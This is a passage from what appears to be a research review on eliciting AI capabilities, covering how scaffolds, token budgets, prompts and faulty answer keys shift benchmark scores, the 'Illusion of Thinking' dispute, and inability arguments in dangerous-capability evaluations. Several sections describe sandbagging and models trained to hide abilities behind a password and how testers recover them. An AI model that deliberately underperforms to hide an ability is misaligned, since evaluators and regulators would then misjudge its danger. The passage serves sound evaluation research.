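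The scores reported for InterCode-CTF have a similar problem. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, say that GPT-4o's score rose from 40% to 92% after five weeks of elicitation. But according to Turtayev and colleagues, who obtained the 92%, the 40% was GPT-4's score on all 100 puzzles, while the 92% was GPT-4o's score with five tries on 85 puzzles. They had excluded the other 15, mostly because those puzzles needed internet resources that were unavailable.

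The comparison is more striking within a single model. On the same 85 puzzles, GPT-4o with the original scaffold solved 30% in one try and 50% in ten. With the better scaffold, it solved 92% in five. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit answers without doing the puzzles, it got nine right, so some of the answers may have been in GPT-4o's training data. But memorized answers would have helped under the original scaffold too, so they can't explain most of the difference.

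No single technique seems to account for the result. When Turtayev and colleagues removed features from their best system one at a time, it still solved at least 73 of the 85. But they did not test it without what they considered their biggest improvement, the instruction to write down a thought before each action.

The clearest disagreement between two testers concerns RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A score of 0 matches the solution the model is given at the start, and a score of 1 matches an expert's solution. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that on four of the tasks, Anthropic got Claude Sonnet 3.6 to score 0.21, while METR had got it to score 0.51. Anthropic's score for the next model, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 therefore differed by about ten times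 as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models.

The post assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, which is plausible, but Anthropic had also modified the tasks and warned that differences in its infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" to METR's. Without runs that change one factor at a time, outsiders can't tell how much of the 0.30 was due to elicitation. The question no longer matters for current models, at least on these tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's run logs, reports a 97% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, using a pass/fail measure that is not comparable with either earlier score.

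### AISI's protocol

Effort can also make a score too high. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 50 questions, and the model has a 50% chance of getting each question right with any of the prompts. The prompts are equally good, but the best of them will score about 63% on average through luck. Reporting that score as the model's accuracy would overstate it by about 13 percentage points.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* sets out a checklist meant to prevent errors in both directions. Testers first establish a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot. They then fix major failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report what failed as well as what worked, in a common format, so that colleagues don't repeat experiments. AISI justifies the effort by citing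 research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

Testers divide the questions into three sets to keep luck out of the final score. They read the model's answers closely on an exploratory set, compare prompts and settings on a tuning set, and use an evaluation set only once, for the score they report. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) suggests two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. In the example above, the winning prompt's score would fall back to about 50% on the evaluation set.

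This protection weakens null results. AISI's suite of short security tasks has 71 items, so an evaluation set of 28% would contain 20. If a model failed all 20 in one run each, its success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 14%, by the exact version of the 3/n rule. The Network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of questions can reserve far more for the final score.

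The same guidance recommends grading every model identically but does not require identical prompts. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, whose score is then a poor measure of what it can do. The guidance also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because some providers serve a degraded version of a model.

### Plotting score against effort

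Readers need a curve of score against effort, not just a single score, to tell whether more effort would have raised the score. The curve can show this at least for the kind of effort plotted. The best recent data measure effort in tokens and come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens a run.

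Testers can draw the whole curve of score against token budget from one set of long runs. For each run, they note how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. The score at any smaller budget is the share of runs that succeeded within that budget. Suppose one run succeeds after 400,000 tokens, another after 2 million and a third after 6 million, while two never succeed. The score is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million.

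Testers usually plot tokens on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. McFadyen and colleagues consider a curve to have levelled off if the score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens near the token limit. By that standard, doubling the budget to reach the limit adds less than about 0.3 points.

The table compares the high end of typical budgets in published tests with the budgets in this experiment. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, since some budgets grew much more than others.

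| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

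The raw gain on TerminalBench was small, but the budget grew by only a third and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench scores, however, had levelled off, with almost no gain from 625 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it rests on 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

If a model's success rate is still rising with its budget when the test stops, the reported score is only a lower bound. On AISI's security tasks, success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Those runs cost about $10 each on average. At that price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,500, which is a small expense for a government laboratory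 but adds up over many models and benchmarks.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. AISI has checked this only for security and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot. If a model fails a week-long task with a budget of 10 million tokens, the failure is almost no evidence of inability, because a capable model would probably have run out of tokens too. In this case, d in the earlier formula is close to zero.

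The token budget can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimated the length of the longest security tasks that the best current models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

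### What a plateau means

A flat curve shows that more effort of the same kind would probably add little. It is evidence of a limit in the model only if the model needed that kind of effort. When McFadyen and colleagues gave no feedback, 92% to 100% of runs on four of the five main benchmarks ended because the model kept repeating the same answer. Few runs used up their tokens, so a larger budget would hardly have helped, but getting the model to try a different idea might have.

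Two other changes raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. When the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, further submissions raised the score by 25 points, compared with 9 without feedback. Such feedback is realistic for someone who can check answers, for example with a proof checker, but not for someone asking a question that nobody around them can answer. Splitting one run's tokens among ten separate runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the same split added only 3 points, and some of the newest models did slightly worse.

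A model that runs out of tokens may not do better with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly hit its token limit on Cybench, a set of security puzzles. Much larger budgets barely changed its success rate, so it was probably spending its tokens on approaches that didn't work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets did raise scores on Cybench, but brought no meaningful improvement on defensive security work, where an agent has to find the right evidence.

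In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), most agents improved at first as their interactions grew longer, but then their accuracy levelled off or fell, partly because they lost answers they had previously got right. McFadyen and colleagues count a run as a success from its first correct answer, whatever the model submits later, so their curves can never fall. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores dropped on most benchmarks. Their main method is right for testing whether a model can produce a correct answer at all, but someone who has no way to pick out that answer should expect the lower score.

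### Can anyone predict the gains still to come?

Testers would like to know how much higher a score could go with methods nobody has tried. Some evaluators think they could forecast a range with enough data. For instance, they might estimate what a model could do if a determined group spent $1 million on elicitation, and take precautions if the top of the range was dangerous. Sceptics doubt that tests of a model's outputs can support such a forecast, and expect it to rest mostly on expert judgement. The two sides largely agree that no test can guarantee that future methods won't reveal greater abilities.

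Past gains are a reasonable guide to how much further a score could rise if a new scaffold rarely doubles the score of a model that people have already tested well. But if new methods sometimes multiply a score by ten, for some models but not others, the range of predicted scores will be too wide to be much use.

Forecasts seem most promising when testers add more of the same kind of effort. The steady rise in AISI's curves suggests that testers could estimate the result of a large-budget run from smaller ones. AISI is working on ways to do this but still lists the question as open. Curves from older models can also be a poor guide to new ones. Until November 2025, extra budget rarely made much difference on security tasks because many models got stuck early, so a forecast based on those models would have badly underestimated how much larger budgets helped the next ones.

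The effects of new methods are much harder to forecast. With Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 in one try, 0.12 in ten and 0.20 in twenty. Every success was a partial solution, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 0.5. With Naptime, the same model reached 1.00 in ten tries.

That model was not quite well tested, however, because Meta's prompt did not allow it to reason, just as the official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. Many of the largest gains have come after a first test that lacked something a serious user would have provided. A forecaster can look for such omissions and should expect a large elicitation gap if there are any. Where testers have already given the model tools, long budgets and several scaffolds, a twentyfold gain is much less likely, though a doubling would not be surprising.

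Even this may overstate the typical gain, because people are more likely to publish a retest that beats the original score than one that doesn't. A better estimate would need a record of serious attempts that failed to raise a score. AISI's protocol requires its researchers to report such failures to one another, so the institute may already have part of that record.

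## When the model does not try or the test is faulty

A larger budget helps little if the model stops trying early. GPT-5.2 made little progress on Erdős problems when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price told it the problems were unsolved, so they learned to prompt it in a way Barreto described to Quanta Magazine as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". By 4 January 2026 they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, a question about divisibility, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

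This evidence is anecdotal. Quanta gives no success rates for the two kinds of prompt, and Price also had fresh copies of the chatbot check each solution, which may have helped more than the prompt did. But others have noticed the same habit. Howlett reports that a basic language model will avoid an unsolved problem by calling it too hard, or else invent a solution, and that developers use scaffolds partly to make the model persist. OpenAI released the prompt behind one of its proofs, and a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* said most of it was there to get the model to put in the effort.

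### Giving up, refusing and running out of room

Even the strongest models sometimes fail to answer problems they can solve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with and without web access. GPT-6 Astra rejected two problems as impossible without web access but solved both with it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved another problem without web access, but with access it kept hitting its output length limit and never returned a valid answer. Each agent had one run per problem in each condition, so a reader who saw only the scores from the condition where a model failed would have concluded that it could not solve the problem.

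A refusal on safety grounds has the same effect on a score. Suppose a tester runs a model 100 times on a task and records no successes, then finds from the outputs that the model declined 90 times. Only ten runs were attempts, and ten failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%, by the exact version of the 3/n rule. With 100 failures, the limit would have been 3%. Leaving out refusals can also mislead, though. If the model declines mostly the tasks it can't do, its success rate on the others will overstate its ability.

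What testers tell a model about its budget may also matter. In the FrontierMath Erdős run, the software metered Astra at a cheaper model's prices. When Astra had spent $300 on a problem, the display showed about $160 spent and $140 left. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the model paced its work accordingly and might have behaved differently with the true figure. Its unsuccessful attempts still ran until they hit the spending limit, so it did not give up.

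### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 a team at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, fail completely once a puzzle gets complex enough. The team used four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers along a line and rearranging stacks of blocks.

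The models had to write out every move without tools, and a simulator checked the moves. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point the reasoning models started to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty of their 64,000 left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

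The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen later said it was a joke, and according to The Decoder, it contained many mistakes. But two of its objections deserved an answer.

One objection was about length. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen allows about ten tokens a move, so a solution for 13 disks would not fit into 64,000 tokens. Lawsen also cites a replication in which a model stopped and wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though the number of trials was small.

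The table shows that the token limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks. The last column gives the chance of a perfect answer for an imaginary model with an independent 1% chance of getting each move wrong.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
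| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0 |

Lawsen first put the limit at about seven disks, assuming that models must repeat the whole list of moves at every step. After commenters pointed out that they don't, Lawsen corrected the figure and argued that the models were choosing to stop early. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper, which dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models usually made an illegal move long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list.

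This reply doesn't rule out a second way of not trying. *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model* quotes notes from a replication in which Claude Sonnet, when given more than about seven disks, stated the problem and the method and then wrote out its moves without thinking about any of them individually. That would explain both the drop in thinking and the early errors.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. The model no longer had to write long answers, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. It did worse when two copies worked together, often moving disks back and forth in endless loops of legal moves.

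The most likely cause is that small mistakes add up. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled at random so that a memorized solution wouldn't help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. But a constant error rate can't fully explain the failures. It would make the first mistake come after about the same number of moves in puzzles of any size, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

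If the trouble is accumulated errors, correcting them should remove it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a 20-disk puzzle into its 1,048,575 single moves and used a separate language model call for each. They sampled answers for each move until one led by a fixed number of votes, and discarded any reply with signs of confusion, such as a badly formatted answer. The system made no mistakes, using fairly small, non-reasoning models.

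Voting works well because the chance of error shrinks rapidly as the required lead grows. If a model gets a move right with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree (the worst case), the right answer wins by k votes with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). With p = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, a wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves, so the model would solve the whole puzzle without an error about 99% of the time. Without voting, the same model would almost never solve the puzzle with ten disks. Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance how to divide the task, so their result shows that models can carry out a very long plan, but not that they can come up with one.

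Lawsen's other objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. With a boat for three people, nobody can get six or more pairs across, and the Apple team had scored every such case as a failure. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay on board and ferry the others over, a pair at a time. The number of pairs had been a poor measure of difficulty, since the model had most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where far fewer sequences of moves are legal.

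Shojaee and colleagues withdrew the cases with six or more pairs but kept their conclusion about the puzzle, because the models they tested had mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve. None of the critics discussed here has explained that failure away. Gemini's success does not explain it either, because Gemini was not among the models tested.

The paper's observations have mostly held up. The models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions by themselves, even when given the method, and they produced less reasoning as the puzzles got harder. The suggestion of a fundamental barrier to reasoning has held up much less well, because weaker models solved a far longer puzzle once someone added a way to catch errors. Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools because they wanted to test whether models could follow the steps themselves,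 and because a program for the Tower of Hanoi is probably in the training data anyway. That is a fair test of working without tools, but many readers took it as a test of what the models could do at all.

### Knowledge that a model does not express

A model may also make a real attempt and still fail to produce something it has stored. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden knowledge in three small open models. They used about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and had another language model mark them. They added the reference answer if it was not among the samples.

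They then compared ways of scoring the answers on the list. Some scores used only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, such as its probability of writing a given answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether that answer is correct. For an internal score, they trained a probe on separate questions. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether an answer is right, based on the model's internal activity as it processes the question and answer.

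Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge of a question by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right one scores higher. By this measure, the probe's scores showed 40% more knowledge, on average, than the best of the other scores. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never came up in 1,000 samples, although "Volvo" did. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "BMW" near the bottom.

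On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. By the 3/n rule, that many failures imply that the chance of a right answer is below 0.3% per try. Yet on 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Repeated failure is therefore good evidence of how the model will respond to that prompt, but it doesn't show that the model contains no information about the answer.

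Some of the 9% may be luck. If the samples for a question contain only five different wrong answers, a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of putting the right answer first, but with 100 the chance is only about 1%. Gekhman and colleagues also used a single wording for each question, so the model might have given some of the answers if prompted differently.

The probe can identify a right answer only when that answer is among the options it is given. Using the probe to choose among the model's sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2%, for the model's default answer, to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32% if the right answer had always been among the samples. Most of this knowledge is not yet a capability in the sense used here, because the model would not answer correctly even with help, but a better method might be able to retrieve it.

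A model can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, and its score will then look like that of a model that lacks the ability.

### Models built to hide an ability

When a tester fails to find an ability in an ordinary model, they can't check whether the model has it. *The Elicitation Game* gets around this by using models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. For some models it uses the standard training method, and for others it introduces one that is harder to undo. The new method is based on circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the internal activity behind an unwanted output. The paper then compares ways of recovering the hidden abilities.

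On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering (altering a model's internal activity while it runs) did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the models with the stronger lock. Combining techniques seemed to help, but the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

These models are positive controls, like the oil drums that the sonar teams detected on the sea floor. The password restores the ability, so testers know it is there, and a method that finds nothing is at fault. Someone who had tried only steering on the multiple-choice questions would have reported a convincing null result about a model that could answer them. The control also has to resemble the real task, because a tester who had checked that prompting works on multiple-choice questions would still have missed the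 hidden ability to write code.

With enough locked models, a tester can estimate d, the chance that the method succeeds on a capable model. Finding nothing in a new model is strong evidence that the ability is absent if the method recovers the ability from nine locked models in ten, but weak evidence if it does so from only three in ten. Ten models is a small sample, though, and even ten successes would be consistent with a true rate of 75%.

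The estimate also assumes that the new model's ability is no harder to bring out than the locked ones. Researchers put these locks in on purpose, and the two kinds of lock already differ in how hard they are to break. An ability that isn't hidden and only needs a better prompt may be much easier to bring out, while one that a model conceals in an unforeseen way could be harder.

### Unsolvable problems and wrong answer keys

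Tests need positive controls too, because a correct answer gets no credit if the grader can't recognise it. Each problem in Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems, which is separate from FrontierMath Erdős, asks for a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy for a computer to check. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch's staff test each checking program on variants of the problem with known solutions. Even so, Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs did not detect correct solutions reliably enough.

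Some of the objects may not exist. A program can confirm that an object has the right properties, but it can't confirm that there is no such object. Other objects may exist but be too large to check. From very rough guesses about each problem, Epoch estimates that at least 10% of the 50 problems, and probably less than 40%, are unsolvable as set. That would be at least 5 problems and probably fewer than 20.

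Epoch left out problems that mathematicians agree have no solution, such as finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, but kept those they disagree about. One of these amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions.

Epoch runs each model four times on every problem, but more runs don't help if the problem is unsolvable. Suppose a quarter of the problems are. A model that could solve all the others would still fail on a randomly chosen problem 25% of the time. If we initially thought there was a 50% chance that a model was this capable, failure on one problem could lower that only to 20%, however many runs the model gets. Failures on three randomly chosen problems would lower it to less than 2%.

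FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids unsolvable problems, because a model may prove either a conjecture or its negation. Neither proof exists if the conjecture is undecidable from the axioms Lean uses, but this is a small exception. A larger drawback of the format is that a correct argument fails if the model can't write it in Lean within the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom think the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason. Epoch avoided Lean in its Open Problems partly to separate mathematical ability from skill at writing Lean, and accepted the risk that some problems are unsolvable.

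Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of Astra's physics answers as errors, but when they went back to the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answer was correct in all of these cases, and its final score with web access was 49 out of 50. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so a mistake in the key makes every correct answer look wrong.

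Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 4 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong. A model that can solve half of the problems will appear to fail about 52 of them, and only about 2 of those failures will be due to errors in the key. A model that can solve 98% will appear to fail about 6, and about 4 of those will be due to errors in the key. A tester should therefore recheck the key most carefully when a strong model seems to have made a mistake.

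Chandra and colleagues also discovered, after the final runs, that two of their questions did not fully specify which conventions to use. They changed the answer key to accept the agents' choices, but a future model could make another reasonable choice and be marked wrong. Even the one problem that Astra failed with web access is a doubtful case. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either. Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution involves some play on the terms in the question, but they kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to make sense of slightly imprecise data.

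## Claiming that a dangerous capability is absent

A mistake in a physics answer key lowers a model's score by a few points, but similar faults matter far more when a developer takes a low score as proof that a model is safe to release. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example by guiding someone through the production of a virus or by breaking into a power company's network. If the model does badly, the developer may argue that it is safe because it lacks the capability to cause that harm, which is called an *inability argument*.

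### The premises of an inability argument

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list the assumptions behind the argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. In their account, testers think of ways the model could cause harm, design safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the testers fail, they infer that the model is probably not dangerous. That inference needs at least four premises.

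1. The testers know the ways in which harm could happen. To prevent misuse, they need only find the routes that human attackers would find, and they can ask biologists and security specialists for help. This is harder if the attacker is a government with its own experts, and harder still if an AI acting on its own could find a route that no human has thought of.

2. The test tasks are good stand-ins. A model that fails the test must also be unable to do the real thing. Suppose a test asks a model to find an unknown flaw in a program. A model that fails might still get into a company's network by writing an email that persuades an employee to hand over a password.

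3. The testers elicit the model's abilities at least as well as an attacker would. GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 100% on Meta's security tasks shows how badly this premise can fail, and a model that sandbags would also make it false.

4. There is enough margin to cover later improvement. Developers can't test continuously, so they look for *precursor* capabilities, easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart grant that a model will probably write basic programs before it writes code with a well-hidden back door. But nobody can show in general that the easier skill comes first, or how long the gap will be. If one improvement in training produces both skills, there may be no warning.

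If each of the four premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 66% chance that all four were true. A false premise makes the low score uninformative, so people should believe roughly what they believed before the test rather than conclude that the model is dangerous.

### Lower bounds and limited claims

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether the testers have brought out the model's best performance. Failures at the separate parts of a task don't show that a model can't do the whole task either, since a model that narrowly fails at each part might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt.

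Failed tests can be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, since testers can sometimes check their methods on models known to have it. But failed tests are not strong evidence when no model has yet shown the ability, because testers then have no known case on which to try their methods.

Barnett and Thiergart also concede that tests could, in principle, settle a narrower question. To assess misuse of an existing model, testers need only get more out of it than attackers can, even if they don't find its true limit. A developer could then claim that nobody who lacks the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and spends less than a certain sum will get useful help from it in the next six months. Testers can have an advantage over such people because they can use a version of the model without safety training and fine-tune it on the dangerous task, while the public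 gets only a monitored service.

Whether a limited claim like this is enough depends on the decision. If the model fails even with all this help, it may be reasonable to offer it through a monitored service, which the developer can change or withdraw. The same evidence would be a poor reason to publish the weights, because anyone could then fine-tune the model for years, including with methods that don't exist yet.

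Even the limited claim depends on keeping the weights secure, because a thief would have most of the testers' advantages. The claim must also hold against all the attackers combined. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, and each has an independent 1-in-200 chance of finding a method that the testers missed. The chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Real attackers copy each other, so they would make fewer independent attempts, but the testers still have to do at least as well as the best attacker.

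Testers cannot use even this limited standard for an AI that might cause harm on its own, because the system might use its abilities better than any human could. Fine-tuning can bring out a skill if testers have training examples of it, but they have none for a kind of attack that no human has invented.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and to stop development if outside experts find the justification inadequate. They also think nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions for autonomous systems, so a strict version of the rule would halt much advanced AI development. Someone could accept their view of the evidence and still reject the rule because they think a halt would be worse than the risk it removes.

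The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires its signatories to satisfy the third premise. Signing is voluntary and can help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, with methods that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers relevant to each risk, and must match the tools and scaffolds they expect people to use with the model. The Code mentions fine-tuning, prompt engineering and extra computation during the test as ways to do this.

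To match an attacker's ability, a developer first has to estimate it. Developers may be able to do this for amateurs, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that information about what governments can do is secret. The duty to match attackers is therefore easiest to check for the least skilled ones.

### Results without a threshold

The 2025 review that compared Anthropic's and METR's scores for Claude Sonnet 3.6 also criticized developers' reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published scores and said that their models were not too dangerous, but they mostly didn't explain how the scores supported that conclusion, even though some of the scores looked high.

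| Developer | Conclusion | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 was close to being able to help novices make biological threats, but not there yet | o3 did well on one test and matched or beat human experts on three others |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently help with the main obstacles to making a weapon | results on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores |
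| OpenAI | its models could not do well enough on professional-level hacking puzzles | its Deep Research system solved 70% of them |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 had no dangerous hacking ability | it did better on three simulated networks than Sonnet 3.7, which had passed two of them |

None of these reports specified what score would have changed the conclusion. The same was true of Google DeepMind's hacking tests, although those scores were low enough to suggest that the model lacked the ability. If a company would have called its model safe at any score the model was likely to get, the verdict is not evidence that the capability is absent, because it would be equally likely if the capability were present. Readers can still learn from the scores, but they have to work out for themselves what score would be dangerous.

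Anthropic also argued that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which it thought might have dangerous biological abilities. But a less capable model could still be dangerous, so the comparison helps rule out danger only if the threshold for dangerous abilities lies between the two models.

Anthropic's 2026 reports on AI research are better in some ways. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) describes the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. A single model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company also meets it if AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. Such a doubling is hard to measure, but readers at least know what would meet the threshold.

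The verdicts have also become more cautious, and outsiders contribute to them. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. METR (2026) tested the model before release and judged that it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, also with stated uncertainty. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

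Outsiders still see too little of the evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed progress speeding up by less than a factor of two. METR read the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. Anthropic's statement was true, but readers of the public version couldn't have known that it was within 2% of its threshold. For a later study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the information could speed up other developers, which may be a good reason, but readers have to take more on trust. The improvements in reporting also come from one developer's work on one capability, so reports on biology or hacking may not have improved as much.

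### Trials with people

A high score on a biology test doesn't show that the model would help a person make anything. Researchers test this with *human uplift trials*, which compare people who have a model with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing the first group's performance by the second's. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means people did twice as well with it.

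OpenAI ran an early trial of this kind in 2024, using GPT-4. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, 100 people in four groups of 25 did research tasks related to creating a biological threat. The ratio was 1.15, which was not statistically significant, meaning that if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large more than 5% of the time. A small trial can easily miss a real effect, so this result doesn't show that the model made no difference.

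A trial's *statistical power* is its chance of finding a significant difference if there is a real effect of a given size. It has the same role as d, the chance that a serious attempt would reveal a capability. Suppose a model improves people's scores by half a standard deviation, enough to lift an average participant above 69% of those without it. A comparison of two groups of 25 would detect that improvement only about 41% of the time. Each group would need about 105 people to reach 95% power, the level Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for safety trials.

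A result can be "not significant" even when the measured difference is large. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Sonnet 4, people with the model scored 1.7 times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but a ratio of 1.7 is still not reassuring.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to learn techniques used in making a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. Everyone had internet access, and half could also use the best models of summer 2025 without the usual safety filters.

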